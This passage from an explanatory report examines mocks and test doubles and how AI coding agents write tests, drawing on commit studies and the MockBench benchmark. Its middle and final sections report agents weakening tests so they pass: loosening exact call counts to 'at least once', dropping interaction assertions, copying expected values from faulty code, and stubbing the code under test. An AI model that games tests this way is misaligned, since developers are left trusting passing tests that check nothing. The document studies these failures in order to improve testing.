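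Developers also said that keeping a mock's behaviour in line with the class it replaced was a major difficulty. According to a TU Delft course that summarises this study and a follow-up, developers who changed an internal detail of a class often had to change the tests as well. One of the three interviewees said he could not remember finding a single bug using mocks. That is one person's memory, but Trenk and Bly report much the same about Google.

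### Real objects or mocks: the dispute

Fowler illustrates the disagreement with an order filled from a warehouse. A "classical" tester creates a real warehouse, stocks it with 50 bottles of whisky, fills an order for 50, and asserts that the order is filled and no bottles are left. A "mockist" tester replaces the warehouse with a mock and expects one call to check that it has 50 bottles, followed by one call to remove them.

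Both testers would replace a mail server. They disagree about dependencies that are easy to use, like the warehouse. Classical testers use the real object if they can, while mockists mock any object with interesting behaviour. (Many of the people Fowler calls mockists dislike the label and don't think there are two styles.)

Steve Freeman and Nat Pryce, the leading advocates of mocks, see them mainly as a design tool. A programmer starts at the outside of the system and writes a test for a piece that needs a helper. The helper doesn't exist yet, so the programmer defines it with a mock, and the calls the mock expects become the specification for the next piece of work. According to *Mocks are not about isolation but about responsibilities* (2009), a report on a talk by Freeman, he argued that an interface lists the methods a programmer can call but not when and how to call them, and that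 a mock supplies this missing information. In a talk summarised in InfoQ's *Mock Roles Not Object States* (2008), the two treat a long or complicated test as a useful sign of a flaw in the code's design.

Mocks also help to locate faults. If every other object in a test is a mock, a bug in the warehouse breaks only the warehouse's own tests. With real objects, it can break the tests of everything that uses a warehouse. Fowler replies that classical testers rarely complain about this, because someone who frequently runs the tests knows that the last edit caused the failures. Trenk and Bly even welcome the extra failures, since they show that the code won't work in production.

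Freeman and Pryce advise against mocking databases and outside libraries, which is where most developers use mocks. The abstract of their paper *Mock Roles, Not Objects*, reproduced in jMock's *Articles and Papers*, says mocks are less interesting for isolating tests from third-party libraries than people think. The outline of a 2004 conference session, *OT2004*, says more bluntly that the group's own early use of mocks at system boundaries turned out to be a bad approach. Their rule, as listed in Practicing Ruby's *Mock objects deeply influence design*, is to mock only types you own. A mock of somebody else's library contains the tester's guesses about it, and the tester can't change the library's interface if the test shows it is awkward.

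A team can follow this rule by putting the outside service behind a small interface of its own, mocking that interface in most tests, and testing the thin layer behind it against the real service. One of Spadini and colleagues' interviewees takes the first two steps for emails and web requests, creating an interface for the side effect and mocking it.

The classical case against mocks is that a test should describe the result and leave the code free to reach it in any way. A mock ties the test to particular calls, so a harmless rewrite can break the test. Fowler also warns that a mock's expectations may be wrong, in which case the tests pass and hide the error. He admits he has tried the mockist style only on toy problems, and says he knows good developers who are happy with it.

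Google's engineers came to a similar view after using mocks heavily. Trenk and Bly write that mocking tools at first seemed right for every job, and that people noticed only after several years and countless tests that the tests needed constant maintenance and rarely found bugs. They present this as experience and give no figures. They also say that the mockist style requires strict design rules that most Google engineers don't follow, so their evidence partly reflects how hard the style is to practise in a large company.

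*Don't Overuse Mocks* (Trenk, Google Testing Blog, 2013) describes a test that is meant to show that a payment processor charges a credit card 500 dollars. The test uses three mocks, and the C++ version expects five calls in a fixed order: check that the server is available, begin a transaction, fetch it, pay, and check the balance limit. The post replaces all this with a test that processes the payment and then checks that the card server's most recent charge was 500. The server would be either a fake or a real one run locally just for the test.

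The new test is shorter, survives a rewrite of the processor, and checks that a charge exists. But a processor that charged the card twice would pass it, because the most recent charge would still be 500. The old test would catch this error because it allows only one call to `pay`. `assert_called_with`, described in the last section, has the same gap. Comparing the card's full list of charges with `[500]` would catch the double payment and keep the advantages of the fake.

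Readers of the post disagreed about what the original test showed. One said that needing a mock is a sign of badly structured code. Another replied that the real sign is being unable to write short, readable tests with mocks, because that means the parts of the program depend too closely on each other.

### Brittle tests and outdated mocks

Pryce defends mocks against the complaint that they make tests break too easily. An article by Pryce, summarised on the jMock site, blames tests that specify too much and advises testers to state exactly what they want to happen and nothing more. Trenk and Bly similarly advise checking only calls that change something, such as sending an email or saving a record. If the code only looks up a user's name, they would have the test check what the code does with the name.

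They also recommend leaving irrelevant arguments unchecked. In their example, a program greets a user with a name, a time of day and a version number. A test about the name should accept any value for the other two. This is good advice for a greeting but risky for a payment, where the card and the amount both matter.

Outdated mocks are harder to deal with. *On Mocks and Mockist Testing* (2010) describes a recurring complaint on programming blogs that tests still pass after a mocked object's interface changes, because they never touch the real object. Hora and Robbes add more generally that a passing test with mocks guarantees success only if the mocks match the real code. Python's autospec, from the last section, detects a renamed method but not one that starts returning cents instead of euros.

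The usual reply is to write contract tests, which check that a dependency really behaves as the other tests assume. The Code Whisperer's *A matter of interpretation with mock objects* argues that a programmer who trusts these contracts has less need to test against the real thing, and that relying on large integrated tests gets more and more expensive. Trenk and Bly use contract tests for fakes, running the same tests on the fake and on the real implementation. For the ledger in the refund example, one could look like this:

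```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("make_ledger", [in_memory_ledger, database_ledger])
def test_ledger_remembers_a_refund(make_ledger):
    ledger = make_ledger()      # order A1, with 30 already refunded
    ledger.record("A1", 50)
    assert ledger.read("A1").refunded == 80
```

If the database version later starts to reject refunds on old orders, a contract test for that case would fail on one ledger and pass on the other, and somebody would know to update the fake. Contract tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to include. Stubs are harder to cover than fakes because every test can set its own return values. Each value needs a contract test to back it up, and nothing fails if that contract test is missing.

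The arguments for the mockist style are somewhat weaker when an agent adds tests to code it has already finished, because the calls are fixed and mocks can't help design them. The tests still help locate faults, but they have all the drawbacks of depending on the implementation. For these tests, the classical preference for real objects seems the better default.

### Older names for the same mistakes

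A test smell is a recognisable pattern in test code that suggests a weakness. Several of the empty refund tests fit smells that human testers named years ago. "The Mockery" is a test with so many doubles that it ends up checking the values they return. "The Liar" is a test that passes but doesn't check what it appears to check.

| Pattern in the refund tests | Closest human counterpart |
| --- | --- |
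| Replaces the function it should check | An extreme case of The Mockery |
| Takes the expected value from the mock | The Mockery |
| Checks only that calls happened | An overused interaction test |
| Checks a copy of the code | The Liar, but only loosely |
| Uses too loose a check | A weak assertion |
| Repeats the bug in the expected value | A regression test recorded from the current output |

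Much of the older criticism is about tests that fail too often, whereas the complaint about agents' empty tests is that they hardly ever fail. A single test can have both faults. In Trenk and Bly's example, a test for a class that sorts numbers replaces the sorting algorithm with a mock and checks that the class called it. The test fails if somebody switches to a different algorithm that works equally well, but passes if the original algorithm has a bug and returns the numbers in the wrong order. Google engineers jokingly call tests like this change detectors.

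Two related problems can occur without any mocks. A rotten green test contains an assertion that never runs:

```python
def test_no_refund_exceeds_the_payment():
    for entry in find_refunds("A1"):
        assert entry.amount <= 100
```

If a bug makes `find_refunds` return an empty list, the loop body never runs and the test passes. The assertion is reasonable and could fail on other data, unlike `assert price == price`. Measuring line coverage on the test file would show that the `assert` never ran. Checking the number of refunds before the loop would catch the bug.

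A pseudo-tested method is one that the tests run but whose body could be deleted without making any test fail. Suppose the refund tests used the real ledger but checked only the payment and the returned number. Every test would run `record`, and a coverage report would mark it as covered, but the tests would still pass if its body were deleted. With a mock ledger, the real `record` never runs, so the report marks it as uncovered. Replacing a mock with a real object can therefore raise coverage without adding a check.

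Two of the patterns have no close human counterpart, and one of them is replacing the code under test. Spadini and colleagues searched the four systems for test files that mock the class they are meant to test, and found none among roughly 38,000 dependencies. Their survey respondents also said they almost never do it. However, the tool looked for mocks of whole classes and ignored Mockito's spies, which can replace one method and leave the rest of the object real. Human testers do sometimes replace part of an object, and one reader of the Google Testing Blog post blamed a "partial mock" for much of the ugliness in its example. All four systems are also in Java, so the result may not hold for Python, where `patch` can replace a single function in one line. Still, replacing the entire thing under test looks very unusual for experienced developers.

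The other is pasting the code into the test file and testing the copy. People have long complained that mocks repeat the logic of the code they replace, and Trenk and Bly warn against stubbing a calculator so that it returns 3 for 1 + 2. But tests like these still call some real code, and the familiar names for bad tests don't precisely describe one that checks only its own copy.

Developers who inherit old code often write tests that are closer to mirror tests. They record the code's output and use it as the expected value, for the same reason that older test generators such as EvoSuite do.

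### Choosing for one dependency

A test needs the real dependency when that dependency is part of what the test is supposed to check. Otherwise, the choice depends on what the test needs from the dependency. The order below follows Trenk and Bly, who prefer real objects, then fakes, and use stubs and interaction checks only where neither works.

| Choice | Use it when | What stays unchecked |
| --- | --- | --- |
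| Real object | It is fast, behaves the same way every time and is easy to build | Errors that it won't produce on demand |
| Fake | The real one is slow or external, and the test needs it to remember what happened | Any difference between the fake and the real one |
| Stub | The test needs one particular answer or error | Whether the real one ever answers like that, and whether the code asked the right question |
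| Mock | The call is itself the result, or the number or order of calls matters | Whether the call has the intended effect |

In the refund tests, `Order` only holds data, so there is no reason to replace it. A mock order would take more lines to set up and could have the wrong fields. The ledger has to store earlier refunds, so a fake is the natural choice, with the contract test above to check it.

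A fake takes more work than a stub, and someone has to maintain it. *tl;dw* (2012), a summary of a talk by two engineers on the Google Code project, recommends one authoritative fake for each service. A coding agent that writes a new fake ledger for each test file leaves the project with several fakes that behave differently. Trenk and Bly want the team that owns the real service to write the fake, and want the fake to raise an error if a test uses a feature it doesn't support. If the owners won't write one, a team that uses the service can wrap it in a small class and write a fake for that class.

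The gateway needs different doubles in different tests. For a successful refund, the payment is the result, so the recording gateway from the last section is suitable. The declined payment, which those tests left out, calls for a stub:

```python
def test_declined_refund_is_not_recorded():
    ledger, _ = one_order()
    gateway = create_autospec(Gateway, instance=True)
    gateway.send.side_effect = PaymentDeclined()
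    with pytest.raises(PaymentDeclined):
        refund("A1", 50, gateway, ledger)
    assert ledger.read("A1").refunded == 30
```

In this test, the ledger is a fake and the gateway is a stub. The expected 30 is the amount the shop had already refunded. The test catches a version of `refund` that writes to the ledger before it pays, because the ledger would then show 80. It also catches a version that ignores the error and reports success.

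The test relies on the real gateway raising `PaymentDeclined`. If the gateway instead returns a status such as `"declined"`, then `refund`, which ignores the return value of `send`, will record a refund that the customer never received, and the test will still pass. The only way to find out what the gateway does is to read its documentation or try the real service. Google likewise warns that when a service has neither a fake nor a server that can run inside a test, mocks may be the only tool available, but the team then has to check the real call with end-to-end tests or by hand.

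## How often agents add mocks, and what those mocks fail to catch

Hora and Robbes found that coding agents add mocks to public code more often than other contributors do, though the gap shrinks in a fair comparison. They quote Kent Beck, the programmer best known for test-driven development, who has complained that AI coding tools sometimes use a mock where the real object would have been fine. They can't tell from their data whether the mocks do harm. The best evidence on that comes from a benchmark published in October 2026, in which agents often got a test to pass but left it with weaker checks than the original.

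### Mocks in 1.25 million commits

Coding agents often sign their commits as author or co-author. Hora and Robbes used these signatures to separate agents' commits from everyone else's in 2,168 GitHub repositories, written mainly in TypeScript, JavaScript or Python. Each repository had at least 10 stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and contained a configuration file for Claude, Copilot or Cursor. The repositories had 1,254,878 commits in total in 2025.

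The researchers called a commit a test commit if it added or changed a test file, which they recognised by its name or folder. They called a test commit a mock commit if it introduced a name containing "mock", "stub", "spy", "fake" or "dummy", or used one of Python's patching tools.

| | Agents | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All commits | 48,563 | 1,206,315 |
| Test commits | 11,035 (23% of commits) | 158,326 (13%) |
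| Mock commits | 3,934 (36% of test commits) | 40,966 (26%) |

Agent commits were more likely than other commits to change tests, and those that did were more likely to add a mock. As a result, 8.1% of all agent commits added a mock to a test, compared with 3.4% of other commits.

Agents added mocks in 36% of their test commits, and that share varied little by tool or language. It was 37% for Cursor, 36% for Copilot and 34% for Claude, and it was 37% in Python and 35% in JavaScript and TypeScript. It varied much more by project. The share was 14% in liam, which draws database diagrams, 64% in promptfoo, which tests applications built on language models, and 70% in the main repository of Home Assistant, a home-automation system.

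With differences that large, the overall ten-point gap could exist only because agents are most active in projects that mock a lot. Hora and Robbes therefore also compared agents with other contributors within each repository that had at least 10 test commits.

| Agent commits in the repository | Repositories | Agents' median mock share | Others' median mock share | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
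| 50 or more | 179 | 36% | 28% | 0.252 (small) |
| 10 to 49 | 282 | 27% | 24% | 0.002 (negligible) |

The effect size is Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when neither group tends to have higher values. A delta of 0.252 means that if you picked one agent share and one non-agent share at random from the busier repositories, the agent share would be higher about 63% of the time, counting ties as half. In the less busy repositories, it would be higher about half the time. However, the median there is based on little data, because agents had typically made only five test commits, one of which added a mock.

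The gap is also narrower in new projects. The published counts give rates of 34% for agents and 29% for everyone else in repositories created in 2025, compared with 37% and 25% in older ones. One possible reason is that people starting projects in 2025 used AI more, including in commits that no agent signed.

In *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests*, Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests (proposed changes that a project can accept or reject) touching a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Much of the rise came from OpenAI's Codex, which first appears in their data in May and was opening more than two thirds of the pull requests by July. The share of Codex's pull requests that touched a test file rose from 31% to 58%. The share for Devin, the only agent with pull requests in the January data, stayed near a third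 throughout.

### How much the gap can show

The comparison group probably includes a good deal of agents' work, because every repository in the sample had been set up for an agent. Developers can commit an agent's work under their own names, and an assistant that completes code inside an editor leaves no signature. This would make the gap between agents and people look smaller than it is. If a fifth of the other contributors' test commits were really agents' work, with mocks added at the same rate of 36%, the rate for people alone would be about 23% instead of 26%. Commits can also be misclassified the other way, because one co-signed by an agent may be mostly a person's work.

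Detecting mocks by name also misses some doubles. The three sound refund tests from earlier used an `InMemoryLedger` and a `RecordingGateway`, which wouldn't count unless someone renamed them `FakeLedger` and `SpyGateway`. Hora and Robbes checked 100 mock commits by hand and agreed with 94 of them. This check measures false alarms, but not how many doubles with other names the method missed or whether agents and people name doubles differently.

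Another explanation for the gap is that agents write more new tests. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests*, examined 633 pull requests that contained tests. Of those made with an agent, 68% changed the code and added new tests, compared with 55% of those made by people. People were about twice as likely to change the code and modify existing tests (44% against 21%). A new test often needs new test doubles, while an edit to an old test can usually reuse existing ones, and a commit counts as a mock commit only if it introduces a name that it doesn't also delete. Some of the difference in mocking may therefore come from differences in the kind of work. The within-repository comparison doesn't remove this problem, because agents and people can do different jobs in the same project.

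A mock also doesn't mean that a test is over-mocked. Home Assistant connects to household devices and outside services, and the project instructs Copilot to mock external APIs, so the 70% is at least partly a result of those instructions. One of the study's example commits contains the MLflow test described earlier, which uses its mock well. A test with no mocks can also be useless, for example if it checks a pasted copy of the code or repeats a bug in its expected value.

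A commit also counts once whether it adds one mock or fifty, because the 36% is the share of test commits that added any mock. The figure doesn't measure how much of the program a typical test replaces with mocks.

### The kinds of double

Hora and Robbes also recorded which words appeared in the names. For the 496 repositories where agents had added at least one mock, they counted the repositories in which each group had used each word.

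| Word in the name | Repositories where agents used it | Repositories where others used it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| mock | 95% | 91% |
| spy | 33% | 51% |
| fake | 32% | 57% |
| dummy | 19% | 40% |

The difference in fakes matters because, if agents do use `Mock` where people would write a fake, as with the refund ledger, their tests will check less.

The table is weak evidence for that. A group that makes more commits has more chances to use each word at least once, and in most of these projects people had made far more commits than agents had. In the median repository with 10 to 49 agent commits, agents had made one mock commit and everyone else had made twelve. One commit is unlikely to contain four kinds of test double. The words also don't reliably identify the kind of double, because Python's `Mock` counts as a mock even when the test uses it only as a stub. It would be more informative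 to compare equal numbers of commits and sort the doubles by what they do.

### Assertion counts, coverage and test smells

Researchers have compared agents' tests with people's on three other measures of test quality, and the agents' tests score about the same or slightly better. But none of the three measures is good at detecting empty tests, so these scores are only weak evidence that agents rarely write them.

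*Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,232 commits that added tests to ten TypeScript projects, chosen because agents had added many tests to them. Agents made 16.4% of these commits. The median agent-written test had two assertions, compared with one for human-written tests. Agents' tests were also slightly longer (12 lines against 11) and had fewer branches. But the number of assertions doesn't show what they check, since a test that asserts `price == price` twice also has two.

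The sample also favours the agents, because it includes only agent tests that people had neither changed nor deleted. A test counted as an agent's only if an agent had written every line, so a single correction by a person moved it into the human group. The researchers took the tests from each project's latest release, which excluded any that someone had already deleted. In one project, agents had made all 26 commits that added tests, but people had removed or modified those tests by the latest release, so the project dropped out of the comparison.

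For coverage, Yoshimoto and colleagues ran the tests before and after each commit. They managed this in only three of the ten projects, with 59 commits by agents and 472 by people. The changes were tiny:

| Project | Statement coverage, agents | Statement coverage, people | Branch coverage, agents | Branch coverage, people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| liam | +0.072 | −0.090 | +0.074 | −0.142 |
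| appkit | +0.030 | −0.001 | +0.183 | +0.008 |
| helper | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.006 | +0.213 |

These figures are average changes per commit, in percentage points. They suggest that agents' tests run about as much new code as people's tests do. Coverage can expose some over-mocking, but liam is an odd project to check for it because agents add mocks there much less often than in most of the projects with many agent mocks.

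The third measure is test smells. Milanese and colleagues compared 6,582 pull requests made with agents and 3,122 made by people, all from repositories with at least 500 stars. About the same share of each included tests (42.9% and 40.0%). In the pull requests that included tests, tests made up 40% of the changed lines for agents and 23% for people. The researchers then used a smell detector to measure how much each pull request changed the number of smells in its test files. The changes differed statistically between agents and people for four of the ten smells, but all the effects were negligible.

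Individual pull requests vary widely around these averages. One pull request made with an agent added 7,624 instances of a single smell, Unknown Test, while the most that any human pull request added was nine. The results table also gives identical agent figures for two unrelated smells, Ignored Test and Magic Number Test, which looks like a copying error.

A more serious problem is that none of the detector's ten smells concerns mocks or assertions that can't fail. They include tests that sleep, print, contain conditions or have no content. The detector might even report fewer smells in the refund tests that check nothing. A detector normally reports Assertion Roulette when a test has several assertions without messages to tell them apart, and Magic Number Test when an assertion contains an unexplained number. The sound test of a 50 refund has three assertions without messages and several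 unexplained numbers, so it should have both smells. The test that replaces `refund` with a mock has one assertion with one unexplained number, so it should have only Magic Number Test.

A detector could find some tautological tests if someone wrote rules for them. The rules could flag a value compared with itself, a patch that replaces the function the test then calls, or a test file that never imports the code it is supposed to test. A more complex rule could trace the planted balance of 20 from the mock's set-up to the assertion and flag that it never passes through `refund`. Rules like these can't find a mirror test, because spotting one requires knowing the right answer. The negligible difference in smells is therefore good news for readability and maintenance, but it is almost no evidence about empty tests.

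### MockBench: filling in missing mocks

Ning and colleagues tested quality more directly with MockBench, a set of 165 tasks built from real projects, 59 in Java and 106 in Python. For each task, they deleted the mocks, stubs and interaction assertions from a working reference test and asked a model or an agent to put them back. In the payment test from the last section, they would delete the mock bank, its list of answers and the check on its calls, but keep the call to `charge` and the check that it returns `True`.

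Six models attempted each task in a single answer, without running anything. The researchers also tested three agents: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal agent that works through a command line. All three ran on DeepSeek-v4-pro, one of the six models, so the Claude Code results don't show how it performs with Anthropic's own models. An agent had five minutes per task and could read files, run the tests and revise its work. The system saved an agent's version only after it passed every test.

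The agents share a model, so comparing them with that model on its own shows what the ability to run tests adds. The table gives the share of test suites that pass on the correct code. It also gives the share of the reference's interaction assertions that the new suite reproduces with the same method, arguments and number of calls, and the share of planted faults that the new suite catches.

| | Model alone | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
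| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Java:** suites that pass | 44.1% | 71.2% | 88.7% | 83.1% |
| Interaction assertions reproduced | 61.2% | 59.8% | 54.0% | 45.7% |
| Planted faults caught | 68.9% | 70.7% | 64.2% | 60.0% |
| **Python:** suites that pass | 82.7% | 79.6% | 95.9% | 84.3% |
| Interaction assertions reproduced | 71.8% | 46.5% | 36.6% | 42.8% |
| Planted faults caught | 97.5% | 89.8% | 69.9% | 81.9% |

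Agents do better in Java because they can read the compiler's errors and fix them. A Java program with a wrong type or a missing import won't compile, and only 59% of the Java suites the model wrote alone compiled. The suites that agents delivered almost always passed, and the remaining failures were tasks where the agent ran out of time.

The agents' interaction assertions were no closer to the reference, and in Python they were much further from it. With the time limit doubled to ten minutes, the average pass rate rose to 92% in Java and 91% in Python, but the match with the reference assertions stayed the same or fell slightly.

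The planted faults all concern calls, and there is one kind for each of the five things that interaction assertions can check, such as the number or order of calls. The researchers kept only faults that at least one interaction assertion in the reference suite caught and no assertion on the results caught. The reference suite therefore scores 100%, and a new suite gets no credit for catching a fault that the reference suite missed.

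In Java, the agents caught 60% to 71% of these faults, and the same model without an agent caught 69%. This is not a clear difference, because the model's score without an agent varied by about ten points over three runs. In Python, the agents caught 70% to 90% and the model alone caught 97.5%, a difference well outside the variation between runs. Ning and colleagues put more weight on comparing the agents with GPT-5.5 alone, which caught 91% in Java. The agents look worse in that comparison, but it mixes the effect of using an agent with the effect of using a different model.

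### "Exactly two calls" becomes "at least once"

One of the Java tasks comes from Zipkin, a system that traces requests between services. The correct code calls `getCassandraVersion()` twice, and the reference test requires exactly two calls. Claude Code first wrote an assertion that required exactly one. When the test failed, it changed the requirement to "at least once".

| Calls the code makes | Exactly once (first try) | At least once (final version) | Exactly two (reference) |
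| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | fail | fail | fail |
| 1 | pass | pass | fail |
| 2 (correct) | **fail** | pass | pass |
| 3 | fail | pass | fail |

The agent was right to change the first version, which rejected correct code. But its repair accepts one or more calls, like replacing `assert_called_once()` with `assert_called()` in Python.

The agent could have made a better repair by working out the required number of calls from the code's purpose, or by copying the number from the error message, where Mockito, the Java mocking library used here, reports how many calls were made. Copying would have matched the reference because the code was correct, but if the code had contained a bug, it would have produced a mirror test.

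The second case is from MyBatis, a library that connects Java programs to databases. The reference test requires a call to `getObject` and forbids any call to `wasNull`, which reports whether the last value read from the database was null. The generated test also requires the `getObject` call but doesn't forbid calls to `wasNull`.

| Version of the code | Reference test | Generated test |
| --- | --- | --- |
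| Correct | pass | pass |
| Calls `getObject` twice | fail | fail |
| Also calls `wasNull` | fail | **pass** |

Both tests pass on the correct code, so running them on it doesn't reveal the difference. Ning and colleagues don't say which model or agent wrote the weaker test.

The two lost checks may not have mattered much. Reading a version number a third time changes nothing in the database, and the faulty MyBatis code discards the value returned by `wasNull`. Trenk and Bly advise checking only calls that change something, and by that standard "at least once" may be the better assertion for Zipkin. But an agent could make the same edit where the number of calls does matter. In the payment test, an "at least once" assertion would still pass if the faulty code requested a third authorisation.

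### Where the generated tests went wrong

The researchers also classified by hand how passing test suites differed from their references. When DeepSeek worked alone, the most common difference involved a stub, in about 70% of the suites they classified. With agents, the most common difference involved an interaction assertion, in 67% of the Java cases and 82% of the Python cases, and the assertion was usually missing.

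These percentages seem to come from fewer cases than the paper suggests. It describes an analysis of 660 failures, but 165 tasks times four (the model and the three agents) is 660, so that number would include every attempt, successful or not. The lone model's Java percentages are all multiples of one seventh, so they may well come from seven suites. The agents' percentages seem to come from about 27 suites in Java and 65 in Python. The pattern for agents is believable, especially in Python, but the contrast with the lone model in Java is less reliable.

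The individual examples closely resemble the loose checks in the refund tests. In Crawl4AI, a web crawler, the reference test checks that the program performs a list of actions in order. The agent checked each action with `assert_any_call`, which ignores their order. In Hadoop, a system for processing large data sets, an agent left out the checks on several calls and checked only the final text.

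Stubs can also be too permissive. Apollo, a configuration service, can release a new setting to selected users first. The reference stub returned "no" for every query except the one for a particular application, client and namespace. The agent's stub returned "yes" for every query, so code that queried the wrong client would still pass the test. The stub in the tax test had the same weakness.

A smaller experiment shows that agents can do better when the assertions are already written. In the Java tasks, Ning and colleagues removed only the stubs and left the reference's mocks and interaction assertions in place. All three agents then passed every task, compared with 61% for DeepSeek alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, their stubs' return values also matched the reference better (0.50 to 0.64 against 0.48), though for Claude Code the gain was only 0.015. The agents may have done better partly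 because they couldn't pass by loosening an assertion, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

### What the benchmark leaves open

Only passing suites receive a score for catching faults, so the lone model and the agents are graded on different tasks. In Java, this could hide an advantage for agents, because the lone model produced passing suites for fewer than half the tasks, presumably the easier ones, while the agents' scores include harder tasks. This explanation works less well in Python, where OpenCode and the lone model had nearly the same share of passing suites (84% and 83%), but OpenCode's fault detection rate was 16 percentage points lower.

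A suite that fails on correct code is useless until someone repairs it. A rough way to account for this is to multiply the share of suites that pass by the share of faults the passing suites catch, which assumes the faults are spread evenly over the tasks. By this measure, an agent is clearly worth using for the Java tasks, where the agents catch 50% to 57% of all the faults and a single answer from the same model catches about 30%. In Python, the agents do worse than the single answer, catching 67% to 71% compared with 81%.

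The reference tests, which the benchmark treats as correct, are also open to question because much of their content comes from the benchmark's makers, who wrote all the Python tests and raised the number of interaction assertions in the Java tests from 61 to 126. A generated test that checks fewer calls than the reference tests may still check as many as the project's own developers thought necessary.

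Using a real object can count as an error. In another Apollo task, the reference mocks a configuration object to return some settings, while the lone model built a real one with those settings. Ning and colleagues list this as a failure to mock, although it follows the usual advice to prefer real objects where they are easy to create. They had also removed the real dependencies' code from the agents' workspace, to imitate cases where it isn't available. The benchmark therefore can't show whether agents mock too much when they have a choice.

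The agents in MockBench also didn't write the code under test, and that code was correct, so the results may not carry over to agents that test their own work.

### The missing number

None of these studies measures what share of agent-written tests are tautological. The closest figure comes from the experiment by Charoosaei and colleagues, in which 41% to 70% of tests passed on both correct and faulty code. Every tautological test must be in that group, so the tautological share for that model and those three Python libraries can't exceed these figures and could be far lower.

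To measure the share, researchers would have to run a large sample of agents' tests against broken versions of the code they are meant to check. That is much harder than searching commits for the word "mock", because each project needs its own set-up before its tests will run. Yoshimoto and colleagues leave this testing to future work.

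## Why agents that check their own code write such tests

An agent can write an empty or mistaken test for several reasons. It may loosen a check until the test passes, copy the expected value from its own code, mock a service it can't reach, reproduce the mock-heavy tests in its training data, or follow a habit that training rewarded. Researchers have studied copying most directly, and the evidence for it is strong. There is also some direct evidence of loosening. The evidence for the other three is weaker, and the explanation based on rewarded habits is mostly inference.

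### A pass looks the same however the agent gets it

Suppose an agent writes the correct refund test, which expects a refund of 50 to leave 20, but its code forgets earlier refunds and returns 50. The test fails. Any of these four edits will make it pass:

| Edit | Test on the current code | Same test on code that forgets earlier refunds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct the code | pass | fail |
| Change the expected 20 to 50 | pass | pass |
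| Assert only that the result is not `None` | pass | pass |
| Replace `refund` with a stub that returns 20 | pass | pass |

After the edit, the agent sees only the middle column. The last column shows whether the test is useful, but an agent learns that only by running the finished test on broken code, which it doesn't do in its usual loop of editing and running. Three of the four edits also change only one line of the test, while the other requires finding the bug.

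In the experiment by Charoosaei and colleagues, the model had up to six turns to revise each test until it passed on the faulty code and covered the changed lines. A test that reveals the fault fails on the faulty code, so the model had to keep revising it. The results include a few fault-revealing tests only because the researchers kept tests that were still failing when the turns ran out.

Real tools have the same flaw. In *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, Mathews and Nagappan (2024) ran tools including Codium CoverAgent and CoverUp on buggy human-written code. The tools rejected tests that revealed bugs and kept tests that asserted the buggy behavior.

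These experiments exaggerate the problem for coding agents in one respect. The model in the study by Charoosaei and colleagues could revise only the test, whereas an agent that wrote both files can also correct the code. The Zipkin repair from the last section has a similar limit, because the code was right and the test did need changing. Neither case shows how often an agent that can change either file changes the wrong one.

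Agents may write weak tests because they don't see how those tests perform on broken copies of the code. This explanation would lose support if agents kept writing equally weak tests after seeing those results.

### The expected value comes from the code

A language model writes each word based on the text before it, so if its own faulty function is already in the conversation, that function influences the test it writes next. According to *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), 15 of 20 methods for generating test oracles with language models supply the program under test, and only 6 supply a specification.

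Early evidence came from asking models to judge whether assertions were correct. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of correct assertions when it saw correct code and 47% when the code had a bug. DeepSeek V3's acceptance rate fell from 55% to 39%. The usual reading is that the models compared the assertions with the code instead of with the intended behaviour.

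But both models also became better at rejecting *wrong* assertions when the code had a bug. GPT-4o-mini rose from 66% to 78% and DeepSeek V3 from 81% to 96%. Both changes would also occur if the models answered "incorrect" more often when the code looked odd, so this experiment is weaker evidence of copying than the first pair of numbers would be on its own.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) tested the idea more directly in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They collected faulty programs that models had written for short Python tasks. For each task, they excluded programs that failed more than half of the reference tests and kept the one that failed the fewest, so the remaining faults were fairly hard to find. Five models then wrote tests from the task description alone, from the faulty program alone, or from both. A test counted as catching a fault if it failed on the faulty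 program and passed on a correct one.

The researchers also imitated a session with a coding assistant by putting the faulty program into the conversation as the model's own earlier answer and then asking for tests. The table shows how many percentage points each model's fault detection rate fell, compared with writing tests from the description alone.

| Model | Description and faulty code | Same conversation as the faulty code |
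| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −9.1 | −10.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −15.2 | −13.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −18.2 | −17.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | −12.9 | −13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −10.7 | −7.9 |

Overall, the models caught about 25% of the faults when they worked from the description in a fresh conversation and about 14% when they had the faulty code in context. Removing the description but keeping the code lowered the catch rate by only another 1.9 points on average, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model.

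Asking the models to reason first or to check their own tests did not close the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it had to verify its work, compared with 4,374 when it worked from the description alone, but still caught fewer faults. Coverage was above 95% for almost every combination of model and method, so it doesn't explain the gap.

Konstantinou and colleagues counted a fault as "triggered" if the faulty and correct programs gave different results at the point the test checked, whether or not the assertion was right. Tests written from the description caught the most faults but often triggered the fewest. Tests written with the code in view were therefore often at least as good at reaching faults, but their assertions more often contained the wrong expected result. The researchers didn't classify the assertions by hand, but copying expected results from the code would produce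 this pattern.

This experiment also separates the effect of copying the code from the effect of requiring tests to pass. The models could revise a test only if it didn't compile, so nothing pushed them to make it agree with the faulty program. The gap between 25% and 14% therefore comes from seeing the code, and a rule that discards failing tests would widen that gap. Charoosaei and colleagues suggest that future studies also evaluate generators without a must-pass rule, to separate the two causes.

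Charoosaei and colleagues found that 37% to 57% of their fault-enforcing tests expected an exception, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing ones. When faulty code crashes, a test that copies its behaviour expects the crash and therefore passes. The model could also see the code from before the change, but tests that expected the old behaviour explained only 0.2% of the cases they could compare.

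Later work on a project rarely corrects such tests. When the researchers carried each fault and its test forward through later changes, 83% to 91% of the tests still passed despite the fault at the end of the period they studied.

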